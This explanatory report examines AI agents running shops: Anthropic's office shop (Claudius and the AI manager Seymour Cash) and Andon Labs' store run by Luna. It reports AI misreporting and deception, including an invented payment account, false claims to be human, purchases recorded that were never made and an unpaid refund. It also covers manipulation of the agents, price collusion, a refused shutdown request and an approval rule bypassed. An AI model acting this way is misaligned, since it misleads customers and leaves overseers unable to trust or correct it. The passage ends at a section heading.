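# Who can reach an AI agent that runs a business, and who answers for its decisions

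## What an AI-run business is and who stands behind it

An AI-run business is a shop, café or similar business in which an AI agent, instead of a human manager, makes daily decisions such as what to stock, what to charge, whom to hire and how to answer a complaint. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying goods and setting prices, as well as answering questions. The documented examples are few and recent. In early 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office in a trial called Project Vend. Andon Labs, its partner in that trial, has since put agents in charge of Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and, as Willison (2026) noted on his blog, a café in Stockholm.

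A customer who thinks Andon Market charged too much for a candle can contact Luna, the AI agent that runs the shop, directly, with no human manager in between. The shop has no price tags to check, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Human attendants greet visitors and restock, but Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists pricing and dealings with customers among Luna's duties. Customers can speak to Luna on a telephone in the shop. NBC News met one customer, the owner of a clinic across the street, who bought granola bars this way. Customers of the office shop also contacted its agent directly, but in writing, on the messaging service Slack.

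This sends the complaint to the party that set the price, and the outcome seems to depend a good deal on the agent. Anthropic reported that customers of the office shop talked its agent into giving them discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and that it gave away some goods, including a tungsten cube. Luna refused to give an NBC reporter a discount on a candle. Discounts are favours, though, whereas an overcharged customer is asking for their own money back.

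### The parties

The deployer is the company or person that puts the agent to work and gives it money, accounts and authority. Andon Market's deployer is Andon Labs. A deployer writes the agent's instructions, chooses its tools and can stop it. It does not have to watch each decision, and Andon Labs avoids doing so on principle. Its Y Combinator company profile, *Andon Labs*, advertises organisations "without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide a mirage.

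The developer is the company that made the underlying model. It may be a stranger to the shop. Luna runs on models from Anthropic and Google, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, and neither of those companies decides what a candle costs. A developer's influence comes earlier, in training. Anthropic suspected that its own training of Claude as a helpful assistant had left the office shopkeeper far too ready to say yes to customers. A developer can also change a model or withdraw it, and so alter every business that depends on it. (Anthropic's office is a poor guide to how these roles divide in general, since there one company made the model, hosted the shop and employed the customers.)

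Staff do what software cannot, such as stocking shelves, and they can tell the agent that it is wrong, though often only after it has acted. In Stockholm the agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff then explained that they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff had to point out that the eggs would probably explode.

Suppliers mostly deal with the agent in writing. They can accept its orders, refuse them or not answer. Luna's post *On Running a Real Business*, written in the agent's voice, mentions vendors who stopped replying. In the office trial, Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

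Policy texts often call the deployer the "operator", which is confusing here because in ordinary English the operator of a shop is whoever runs it from day to day, and in these shops that is the agent. The Y Combinator profile, for example, describes Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, as a "vending machine operator", although the point of the company's vending machines is that software operates them. This report uses "agent" for the software and "deployer" for the company because the law will need to distinguish between them.

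### To talk, to instruct, to overrule, to obtain a remedy

Someone who can reach an agent may have no power over it. A customer using the shop telephone can talk to the agent, meaning send it words and get words back. Instructing the agent means giving it directions that it is set up to follow, as the deployer does in the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before anything else. Overruling it means blocking or reversing its decision whether it agrees or not, which requires control over something outside the agent, such as the bank account or the checkout. Obtaining a remedy means recovering what you are owed from a person or company that a court can order to pay.

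It is easy to confuse talking to an agent with instructing it, because the deployer's instructions and customers' messages both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which to act on. One employee, a customer with no authority over the office shop, changed how it did business by suggesting that it take pre-orders for unusual goods. The agent promptly announced a "Custom Concierge" service. But this kind of influence lasts only as long as the agent goes along with it, and a customer who fails to persuade the agent has no other way to influence it.

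The deployer can also step in, but according to Luna's post, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day and most go ahead without human input. These include orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, consignment deals with artists and changes to employees' schedules. The agent turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks, when it lacks some capability or when it is uncertain about strategy. The post may overstate the agent's independence, since it is a reply to sceptics who doubted that the agent was really in charge. If the description is right, though, escalation (passing a matter to a human who can decide it) begins when the agent judges that it should. With an approval gate, an action waits until a human agrees, whether or not the agent sees a problem. The arrangement in the post does not cover a customer who thinks the price is wrong when Luna thinks it is right, because nothing has broken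 and the agent is not uncertain.

A customer seeking a remedy may get a refund from the agent. If the agent refuses, more conversation will not help, and the customer needs to find the deployer, a company they may never have heard of. The Star's reporter found no sign on the front of the shop.

### How an agent works for months, and why it forgets

The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Engineers call the software around the model scaffolding. When a customer's message arrives, the scaffolding combines the system prompt, the recent conversation and any stored notes that seem relevant into one text, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up a product, sends an email or changes a price at the checkout. The scaffolding carries out each request, adds the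 result to the text and calls the model again, until the matter is done.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and running a shop fills it quickly. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper tools for keeping notes on such things as current balances and projected cash flow, because the full history of the business would have overwhelmed the window. A long-running agent, one that works this way for weeks or months, is a little like a new manager each morning who knows the trade but knows this shop only from written notes.

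So an agent can break its own rule in several ways. It may never have written the rule down. It may have written it down, but neither the agent nor its scaffolding retrieved the note when it was needed. Or the rule may be in the text the model reads, but a customer's plea a few lines later may influence the model more. These failures look alike from outside. For example, the office agent announced that it would abolish discount codes after an employee questioned the sense of a staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff. Within days it was offering the codes again. Anthropic counted learning and memory among the trial's substantial difficulties but did not trace this relapse to one cause.

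That model dates from early 2025, and newer ones handle long texts better, but the problem remains. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Luna had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded the agent of a policy it had written itself.

Notes can also be wrong. The office agent's notes once recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, and a model that later reads such an entry has no memory of its own to check it against. If the agent promises a customer on Monday to refund the overcharge by Friday, the promise must still be in its notes on Friday, and the agent must read it. By contrast, the model receives the deployer's standing instructions every time it runs.

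### What METR's time horizons do and do not measure

Agents have become much more capable, and the best-known measure of this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

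Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR records how long skilled humans take to complete a set of tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the office shop, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. The rise from there to 27 hours is about thirtyfold in twenty months, but the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between. It changed them because the existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, as METR warned in May 2026 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

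The horizon measures how difficult a task is, by how long it would take a human. METR explicitly rejects reading it as how long an agent can work alone, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can run a shop for 27 hours before it needs help. Nor do many small jobs add up to one long task. In METR's own example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still a one-hour task done a thousand times. Running a shop is much more like those thousand problems, since hardly any decision in a boutique would take a competent human even an hour.

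The shop needs to get small things right nearly every time and keep them consistent with each other. A 50% success rate is a poor measure of that. An agent that makes thirty decisions a day and gets 99 in 100 right will still make about nine wrong ones a month, including some about prices. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% reliability, which would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Its tests also give each model six independent runs at a task, while a shop has only one run, so stock from a bad order in March is still on the shelf in April and a mistaken note is still in the file.

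METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can score. METR calls them "cleaner" than most paid labour, which involves other people and has no automatic mark. Its earlier research found that agents did worse as tasks grew messier. The November update seems to support this, at least for judgement in research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six current models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Selling candles may well require less expertise than research, but it involves strangers who want discounts,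 and METR's scores don't measure how well a model will handle them in its fourth month.

### Software is not a legal person

A legal person can hold rights and owe duties in its own name, which includes owning money, signing a lease, employing people, suing and being sued. Humans and companies are legal persons, but software is not. According to Luna's post, the agent owns the outcomes of the shop. That may be a fair description of who makes the decisions, but in law the agent owns nothing, including the money in the bank account it uses to pay suppliers. It cannot be an employer either. Luna chose the staff of Andon Market, but Andon Labs formally employs them, Fortune (2026) reported. For each thing the agent does, the law therefore has to identify a human or a company whose act it was, a step called attribution. The deployer is the obvious candidate, though deployers do not always accept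 responsibility. Air Canada, for example, disputed that it was responsible for what its website chatbot had told a passenger. Any refund Luna offers the customer with the candle is Andon Labs' money, and if Luna refuses a refund, the customer's claim is against Andon Labs.

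## Anthropic's office shop: customers message the agent, and its manager is another AI

The shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office began as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic called the agent that ran it Claudius. Employees messaged Claudius in Slack to request a product, haggle or report a delay. In *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article on the company, Lewis-Kraus remarked that Claudius, unlike most executives, was always available to customers.

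Claudius dealt with customers directly but reached suppliers only through humans. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the June 2025 account of the trial's first phase, the agent's email tool for placing orders could not send real emails, and its messages went to Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler. Willison noted in a blog post on the trial, also titled *Project Vend*, that humans reviewed these emails before anything reached the outside world.

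Andon Labs' staff also restocked and inspected the shop. Claudius's system prompt listed their email address and hourly fee for physical labour, and allowed it to ask them questions for free. The part of the prompt that Anthropic published has no instruction on when to put a customer in touch with a human. This hardly mattered in this shop because the customers worked for the company hosting the trial and could ask a colleague, which members of the public could not have done.

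A human also had to complete every purchase. Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface in both phases so that Claudius would have to check with someone before it bought anything. This approval requirement covered only what the shop bought. Claudius could change prices at the checkout and hand out discount codes without asking anyone, and the shop lost a good deal of money that way.

### What customers did with open access

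Employees soon found that Claudius would bargain. Some made up discount codes, and one got 100% off, according to Lewis-Kraus. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. On one day in April 2025, selling cubes too cheaply cut its net worth by 17%. The approval gate didn't prevent this, because buying the cubes would have been safe if Claudius had then charged enough for them.

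Claudius refused some customer requests, including those for methamphetamine and medieval weapons, and it also ignored some good advice. One customer pointed out that it made no sense to charge $3 for a Coke Zero beside a staff refrigerator that stocked the same drink for free, but Claudius kept the price. Customers had more success asking Claudius for favours than offering it a profit. When one offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

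Some of Claudius's errors put customers' money at risk. It took payments through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. (Lewis-Kraus writes that Claudius itself paid into the invented account, which seems inconsistent with its lack of a payment interface.) Asking Claudius to confirm the account details would not have been a reliable check, because Claudius had made them up.

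An episode on 31 March and 1 April 2025 also involved customers' complaints. Several customers had written about orders that never came, Lewis-Kraus reported, and Claudius emailed Andon Labs' management to complain about an employee's conduct. By Anthropic's account, Claudius had imagined a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, and reacted badly when a real employee told it that there was no Sarah. It threatened to find another company to do the restocking, and said it had telephoned Andon Labs' main office. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that it had hallucinated the call and that the company had no main office. Claudius then claimed to have visited in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional family's address in The Simpsons.

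The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes. Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team, and it stopped claiming to be a person only after it noticed the date and explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic never established the cause, but it conceded that the set-up had been somewhat deceptive, because Claudius had been told it was using email when it was actually using Slack.

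These customers knew they were dealing with software. A member of the public who wanted to reach a human might well have stopped looking if the agent had claimed to be one. Claudius also handled the complaints about missing orders badly, passing them on to Andon Labs as an accusation against its staff.

### Seymour Cash, the AI manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December account of the shop's second phase, describes newer models, better tools, more machines in New York and London, and a chief executive for the business, an AI agent named Seymour Cash. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs explained on Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast episode from June 2026, that Claudius was not putting the shop's finances first, so Andon Labs created Seymour Cash and prompted it as strongly as it could to pursue profit.

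Andon Labs also split Claudius into parallel branches because one agent could not keep up with ten Slack conversations at once. The branches shared some memory, and customers still felt they were talking to a single agent.

Seymour Cash set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius reported back in a Slack channel the two agents shared. On paper, every financial decision needed the chief executive's approval, and no price could have a margin below 50%, so an item costing $2 had to sell for at least $4. Formally, this was also an approval gate, with an AI in place of the human. In the message that set out these rules, Seymour Cash gave the gap to its revenue target as $12,287.25, about $64 less than its own figures imply.

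After Seymour Cash became manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour Cash denied over 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund loses the shop more money than a 20% discount because it returns the full price. Anthropic suggested that the business may have begun to make money in spite of Seymour Cash, its chief executive.

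The totals do not show whether customers were owed those refunds, as they would be if they had paid for a drink that never came, or had just found a new way to get things for free. The fall in discounts is also hard to credit to Seymour Cash alone, because the models, tools and prompts changed over the same months and, as Anthropic acknowledged, employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

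Backlund said that Seymour Cash started out as a tough boss who watched the margins. Claudius would answer that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour Cash would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two would hold the same view of whatever they were discussing. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and so sharing many of the same blind spots. Petersson guessed that both were still helpful assistants underneath, and that over hours of talking to each other they drifted back to behaving that way as their context filled with their own messages. A simpler weakness is that Seymour Cash learned about the customer from Claudius, which had already taken the customer's side.

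People at both companies sometimes woke up to find that the two agents had been writing to each other all night about "eternal transcendence". More forceful prompting eventually stopped this. Andon Labs publishes some of the misbehaviour it finds, such as in its *Safety Report August 2025*, but Backlund said the company was probably missing some things in the logs.

An AI manager may work better with newer models. By June 2026, Backlund said, Seymour Cash was running new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and needed less supervision over low prices. By then the agents could also buy from Amazon themselves, so the human step Anthropic had required in 2025 apparently no longer covered every purchase. Seymour Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour Cash would buy it instead. Claudius had already started the checkout, did not read the message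 in time and reported that it had placed the order. Seymour Cash complained that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed. A manager that controls only a chat channel can overrule an agent only if the agent reads the message. Anthropic's earlier restriction did not depend on messages, because Claudius had no payment interface and could not pay.

### Why procedures helped more

Anthropic found that forcing Claudius to follow procedures helped more than giving it a manager. In the first phase, Claudius would answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, it was instructed to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the answers were more realistic. The inventory system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and Claudius could create payment links to collect money before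 ordering anything. From October 2025 the business made steady weekly profits, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

Anthropic described this as rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters". It did not test the changes one at a time, so its ranking of them is the judgement of people who watched the shop, but there are two good reasons to believe it. The procedure applied before Claudius had promised a customer anything, whereas Seymour Cash often came in afterwards, when Claudius was already inclined to be generous. The procedure also brought in facts from outside the conversation, such as a supplier's price, which customers could not change by pleading.

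Dividing up the work also helped. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls, many of which sold at a decent profit. Anthropic thought Clothius was more successful than the chief executive, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

All these measures concern quoting, ordering and selling. Anthropic described no procedure for a customer who thought Claudius had treated them wrongly. That customer would have had to complain to Claudius itself.

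### The election and the onions

Before Seymour Cash started as chief executive, Claudius asked employees to vote on the new executive's name. The vote was easy to rig. Petersson recalled a customer who claimed that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had confirmed that every Apple employee backed the customer's suggested name. Claudius counted 164,000 votes for it.

Accounts of how the vote ended differ. In Anthropic's version, an employee named Mihir proposed the name "Big Dawg", and a colleague assured Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. The colleague then suggested changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the job. The project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour Cash. Petersson remembered a man who persuaded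 Claudius that the vote was about who should be chief executive, got his friends to vote for him, and resigned the next day.

The difference matters to the question of who can overrule such an agent. If the overseers stepped in, humans used their control of the system, but if the winner resigned, the shop recovered its management because a customer chose to give it up. Claudius did not notice the mistake in either version.

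A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash, by then the shop's manager, responded enthusiastically and drew up terms. The engineer would buy 400 pounds of onions directly in January, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and a fixed $0.65 a pound. If onions then cost $0.80 a pound, the shop would owe the engineer $60, and if they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. The request to buy onions had become a bet on their price, and another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for the "initial overreach".

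Here the AI manager had made things worse, and the correction depended on an employee who saw the conversation and knew an obscure law. In a similar case, an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, and Claudius offered this employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee told Claudius it had no authority to hire anyone, and it backed down, adding that the chief executive would have had to approve the hire anyway.

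The same openness let one customer mislead the agents and another correct them. The correction was possible because colleagues could read what was going on in Slack, whereas nobody overhears a customer's telephone call to Luna. Even in Slack, relying on customers to correct the agents is not very safe. Seymour Cash seems to have accepted the legal objection as readily as it had accepted the contract, and it might also have believed a customer who invented a law.

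### Two newsrooms test the agents

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had largely lost interest in tricking Claudius, so the company brought in The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters could try the set-ups from both phases. Customers of the newsroom machine paid on the honor system, and a human stocked it, according to Neatorama's *Can AI Run a Business?* (2025). Journalists wrote to Claudius directly and persuaded it to order a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and then to give everything away in what Claudius called an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All". It spent more than twice its budget, according to AdExchanger's *Anthropic’s Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine*. When Seymour Cash joined as supervisor, the journalists outwitted it as well. The team in charge ended the experiment after three weeks, according to Wilkins's *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending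 Machine*. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), a machine-written database entry, puts the losses at over $1,000, though it covers the office machines as well as the newsroom.

Journalists looking for a story probably test an agent harder than most customers do, and Anthropic had added no special defences against manipulation. But the journalists only sent messages, which any customer can do. The PlayStation purchase also casts doubt on having a human complete purchases as a safeguard. If the newsroom machine kept that rule, a human bought the console, presumably because their job was to carry out the agent's orders and not to question them.

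Andon Labs' agents were harder to fool by June 2026, when about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried one called Vendo, whose job was to get items for people attending a conference in Arizona. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused to supply firearms, edible insects or marijuana, which is legal in Arizona. Claudius had also refused forbidden goods in its first month, so Vendo's rejection of a forged letter is stronger evidence of improvement. One editor had used Claude to write the letter on a hotel's letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff and presenting the request as officially approved. According to Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona*, Andon Labs' technology also runs on Claude, so the same family of models probably wrote the forgery and rejected it. However, Lichtenberg doesn't mention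 anyone asking for a discount, and requests for discounts had been Claudius's great weakness.

Vendo did worse at filling orders. Dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of several orders and recorded that it had bought items when it had not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Before then, Vendo would presumably have told anyone who asked about a missing item that it had already bought it.

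An agent that resists tricksters may also refuse customers who are in the right. Andon Labs' founders recounted on Latent Space that in Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business, a customer asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a refund on a faulty product worth about $3.50. The model promised the refund but never paid it, after reasoning that every dollar mattered. Later models have also dealt unfairly with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol proposing a minimum price to its competitors and soon selling below it. No real customer lost money in these simulations, but the unpaid refund is almost the reverse of what happened in Anthropic's office, and a customer who is wrongly denied a refund needs to reach a human more than one who has persuaded the agent to hand over a tungsten cube.

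A member of staff at Fortune also asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. Petersson, with a smile, brought up a possible "self-preservation instinct". A more ordinary explanation is that the person had no authority to give the order. If any customer could close the shop by sending a message, so could a competitor or a practical joker, and Vendo was right to refuse for the same reason that it was right to reject the letter. To test for self-preservation, Andon Labs would have to give the order itself, through a channel that customers cannot imitate.

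A customer who asks to speak to a human about an order wants to be heard by someone with authority, which is a much smaller request than taking over the business. The agent can give them an address or pass on the message and carry on trading, at almost no risk to the deployer. If it refuses, the customer can complain only to the agent they are complaining about. The Fortune employee mentioned a human but asked for a transfer of control, so Vendo's refusal doesn't show how it would have answered a plain request for a contact. Some requests fall in between. A customer who says that the checkout is charging everyone twice, and demands that the agent shut down at once, has no right to close the shop, but the agent should stop taking payments until a human has looked at the checkout.

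## Andon Market in San Francisco: customers must speak to the AI to buy

Andon Market is open to anyone who walks in, whereas the people who tested Claudius and Vendo mostly worked for the companies that hosted them. The shop opened in April 2026 on Union Street, in San Francisco's prosperous Cow Hollow district, and sells candles, books, games, art prints and food. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, the founders of Andon Labs, signed a three-year lease, put $100,000 in a bank account and told Luna, the AI agent that runs the shop, to make a profit, according to a New York Times article that The Star republished. Luna then found painters and contractors, advertised for staff, interviewed candidates and wrote an employee handbook.

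Luna can use the bank account, email, Slack, a telephone system and software for ordering, pricing and scheduling. It also has a payment card, which The Star calls a debit card and Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) calls a corporate credit card. A debit card would normally limit Luna to the money in the account, whereas a credit card could let it run up debts that Andon Labs would have to pay.

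Luna cannot open the door, fill a shelf or stop a shoplifter, so it needs staff. Several reports mention two employees, but The Star lists pay for three: a man earning $24 an hour and two women earning $22. Luna told The New York Times that the man had more experience.

### Buying a mug

The white mug with the shop's smiling logo has no price tag because the founders wanted customers to have to talk to Luna. To buy it, a customer picks up a telephone receiver attached to an iPad at the front of the shop, and Luna asks what they have chosen. When the customer describes the mug, Luna says "Nice choice!" and gives the price, $28. Luna also said "Nice choice!" about pistachios for $14 and a bar of soap for $10. The customer then pays by card, since the shop does not take cash.

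The technology does not require customers to talk to Luna. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Andon Labs makes them call Luna because it wants people to experience checking out with an AI. In iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, a blogger describes scrolling through dozens of products on the iPad to find the right one, paying there, and finding out only afterwards that Luna could have taken the order. Customers could therefore buy without talking to the AI, at least on that day, but the clerks took no part in the sale either way.

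Customers who phone the shop speak to Wren, a second agent that Luna briefs. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna admitted that Wren had given some customers wrong information and had promised to call people back, although the shop's agents can only receive calls. The interviewer had waited for one of these calls. Luna apologised and said it should have sent an email. A customer who phones about a wrong charge could receive the same promise, and Luna would not know to write to them unless Wren reported it.

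Customers can easily ask for a lower price, and a clerk told Sources that this is the most consistent thing they do. One customer, Elliot Lee, tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie while an Axios reporter was in the shop. Luna held its price, refused to explain its margins and referred some of his questions to an "assistant". It was more open with the press, telling Sherwood News that a tungsten cube, the product Claudius had lost so much money on, cost the shop $162 and sold for $225.

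During Lee's visit, the touchscreen displayed a note in which Luna reacted enthusiastically to a reporter's presence. Lee concluded that Luna was listening to the conversation. If so, customers who think they are only asking about a hoodie may also be revealing to Luna who is with them.

A customer who wants to complain to the manager has to reach Luna, and NBC News, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, described the same corded telephone as the way to talk to it. The clerks can help with small things. When the blogger told one of them that the bathroom soap came in a large, awkward jug, the clerk replied that a solution was on its way. The blogger also complained on X, and learned that the jug had been a gift from Andon Labs. The clerks presumably can do little about a disputed price except pass the complaint on to Luna, which sets the prices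 and directs their work.

Since the shop takes only cards, a customer who has paid too much can dispute the payment with their bank, a process Luna does not control. They may have trouble proving what the price was, because there is no tag to photograph.

Customers depend partly on human staff to reach Luna, because the shop has to be open for them to use its telephone. In April, Luna muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days, and customers could not have used the phone during that time. Luna also takes calls and emails from outside, but Andon Market's home page, which gives the address and opening hours, does not name a human for customers to contact or mention Andon Labs.

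### Artists, applicants, journalists and staff

Artists deal with Luna over larger sums than most customers do. Melissa Ayr filled out forms and then negotiated directly with Luna over which of her pieces the shop would display and on what terms, Axios reported. Some local makers sell there on consignment, leaving their work in the shop and receiving their share when it sells. An ordinary supplier can ask for payment before sending more stock, but these makers have to trust Luna's records of what has sold.

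Luna told Sherwood News that it had spent part of one night checking the figures for an artist and preparing statements. A careful human shopkeeper would do the same, but might not get to it for weeks. Luna's statements may contain mistakes, though, since it also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. An artist who thinks a statement is wrong has to raise it with Luna, unless they know whom to ask at Andon Labs.

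Job applicants had less information than customers because they could not look round a finished shop or question a clerk. Luna both interviewed them and decided whom to hire. One woman who got a job told Sources that her telephone interview went smoothly, but she found it jarring that Luna revealed it was an AI only towards the end.

Journalists have the best access to both Luna and the founders. Luna answered ten emailed questions from The New York Times, although it did not explain why it offered no benefits, and gave Sherwood News a long phone interview. The founders have spoken to outlets including Fortune, Observer and Sources. This is unsurprising, because Andon Labs opened the shop partly to start a public discussion, but it means that a reporter can probably reach a human more easily than a customer can.

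Staff reach Luna on Slack. Felix Johnson, one of the first employees, told The New York Times that it checked in often and had a kind tone. In August an employee told Pirate Wires, for *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), that the job was the easiest he had ever had and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". He worried that Luna was not running the shop profitably.

Luna's kindness as a manager can cause trouble. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, which summarises an Inc. article, reports that Luna answered "no worries" when employees were late, offered to lend one of them money and came close to breaking labour laws. Employees can turn to a human organisation, Andon Labs, which formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Lichtenberg reported that the company wrote at the launch that no one's livelihood depended "on an AI's judgment alone", though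 it qualified this with "for now".

### What Luna says about itself

On Andon Market's home page, Luna introduces itself as an AI and presents this as a reason to visit. Customers who have not seen the page may learn this late, since the shopfront has no sign, and Axios met some who found out only as they walked in. They can still leave without buying anything. The job applicant who found out near the end of her interview had more at stake, and Luna had no marketing reason to tell her.

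Luna is much less reliable about who owns the shop. It writes on the home page, "I own this store." In the interview with Sherwood News, it called itself the owner but then said, correctly, that Andon Labs fully owned the business. When the interviewer asked who employees would bargain with if they formed a union, Luna named itself, as the "owner and operator". The union would actually have to bargain with Andon Labs, which employs the staff.

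Most customers will take "AI-owned" as a slogan, which does them no harm until they need something from the owner. An unpaid artist or an employee with a pay complaint needs the name of a company that can be held to its obligations, but the home page gives them Luna's name instead.

Asking a member of staff might not clear this up. Axios reported that, according to Johnson, "Anthropic and its Andon Labs arm" would pay the rent and running costs. Andon Labs is a separate start-up that tests AI models for several developers, not an arm of Anthropic, which makes the model Luna runs on. The mistake may be the reporter's and not Johnson's, but either way someone who had visited the shop and asked questions got the wrong idea of who was behind it.

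Luna also overstates how creative its employees' work is. It told USA Today that AI handles the mundane tasks so that human employees can focus on creative decisions, Moneywise reported. But at Andon Market, Luna designed the logo, chose the music and arranged for the mural to be painted, while the employees received packages and stocked the shelves.

### How much does Luna decide?

Petersson told Fortune that Andon Labs' AI-run businesses have no human decision-makers. Some press coverage made similar claims. *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) described the shop as "fully operated by an AI model", and Sources wrote that Luna had authority over every meaningful decision, including the opening hours.

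Luna itself claims less authority. It told Sherwood News that it needs the board's approval to change the opening hours, make a large capital purchase or change a policy. It said it regularly works with three people at Andon Labs: Leah Stamm, who handles finances and some approvals, and Christopher and Axel, who look after the systems. This account may be wrong, as Luna's claim to own the shop was. But Luna plays up its independence in its post for sceptics and on the home page, so its admission that it needs permission is more believable than another claim of independence would be.

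The Hustle reports that Luna has granted employees days off even when this forced the shop to close. If Luna does need approval to change the hours, it has bypassed that rule, probably unintentionally. A human who has to approve new opening hours would not necessarily see a request for leave, although the effect on customers that day is the same. A better rule would require approval for any decision that closes the shop, including granting leave.

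Stamm has also corrected Luna on routine decisions. Luna kept reordering bottled water without considering whether the shop needed to sell it. When Stamm pushed back and asked it to think about the order, Luna cancelled it and offered tap water instead. Another time, by Luna's account, she told it to stop deferring so much, do the analysis and make the decision. Even then, a human was deciding how independent Luna should be.

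It is hard to say who decided to cancel the water order. Luna cancelled it, and a log might well record this as the agent's decision. But Luna had apparently seen no problem with the order until someone with authority over it raised the matter, and an agent inclined to agree with people may treat a pointed question much like an instruction. Similarly, Luna dismissed an employee in August only after what Andon Labs called "a nudge from us".

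Humans were more plainly involved in setting up the shop. Petersson said, in an NBC News report quoted by Slashdot, that the founders "helped her a bit" with things like signing the lease, and that Luna sometimes struggled with permits. "Helped" understates the founders' role in the lease, because Luna could not have been the tenant.

The founders also say they are "monitoring every interaction", Observer reported, but the mistake with the toilet seat covers suggests that monitoring did not prevent much. Either nobody noticed the mistake in time, or the founders let Luna go ahead to see what would happen, which is quite possible in an experiment designed to find out what an agent does wrong. A customer therefore can't assume that a human who can see a bad decision will stop it.

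Humans chose the premises, signed the lease and set the goal. By Luna's account, they also still approve the larger decisions and send some smaller ones back. The phrase "no human decision-makers" is therefore wrong for the business as a whole, though it fairly describes an ordinary day at the shop in the sense that Luna picks the chocolate and prices the mugs without asking.

After the shop opened, a commenter on the website Hacker News asked for logs separating human decisions from AI decisions, but Luna replied with only a few examples it had chosen. Andon Labs probably has better evidence, because it says it analyses Luna's traces, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. It could use them to count how many of Luna's decisions needed approval and how many changed after someone on the board questioned them. The second count would be more revealing, because the first would miss cases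 like the bottled water.

### Who carries the losses

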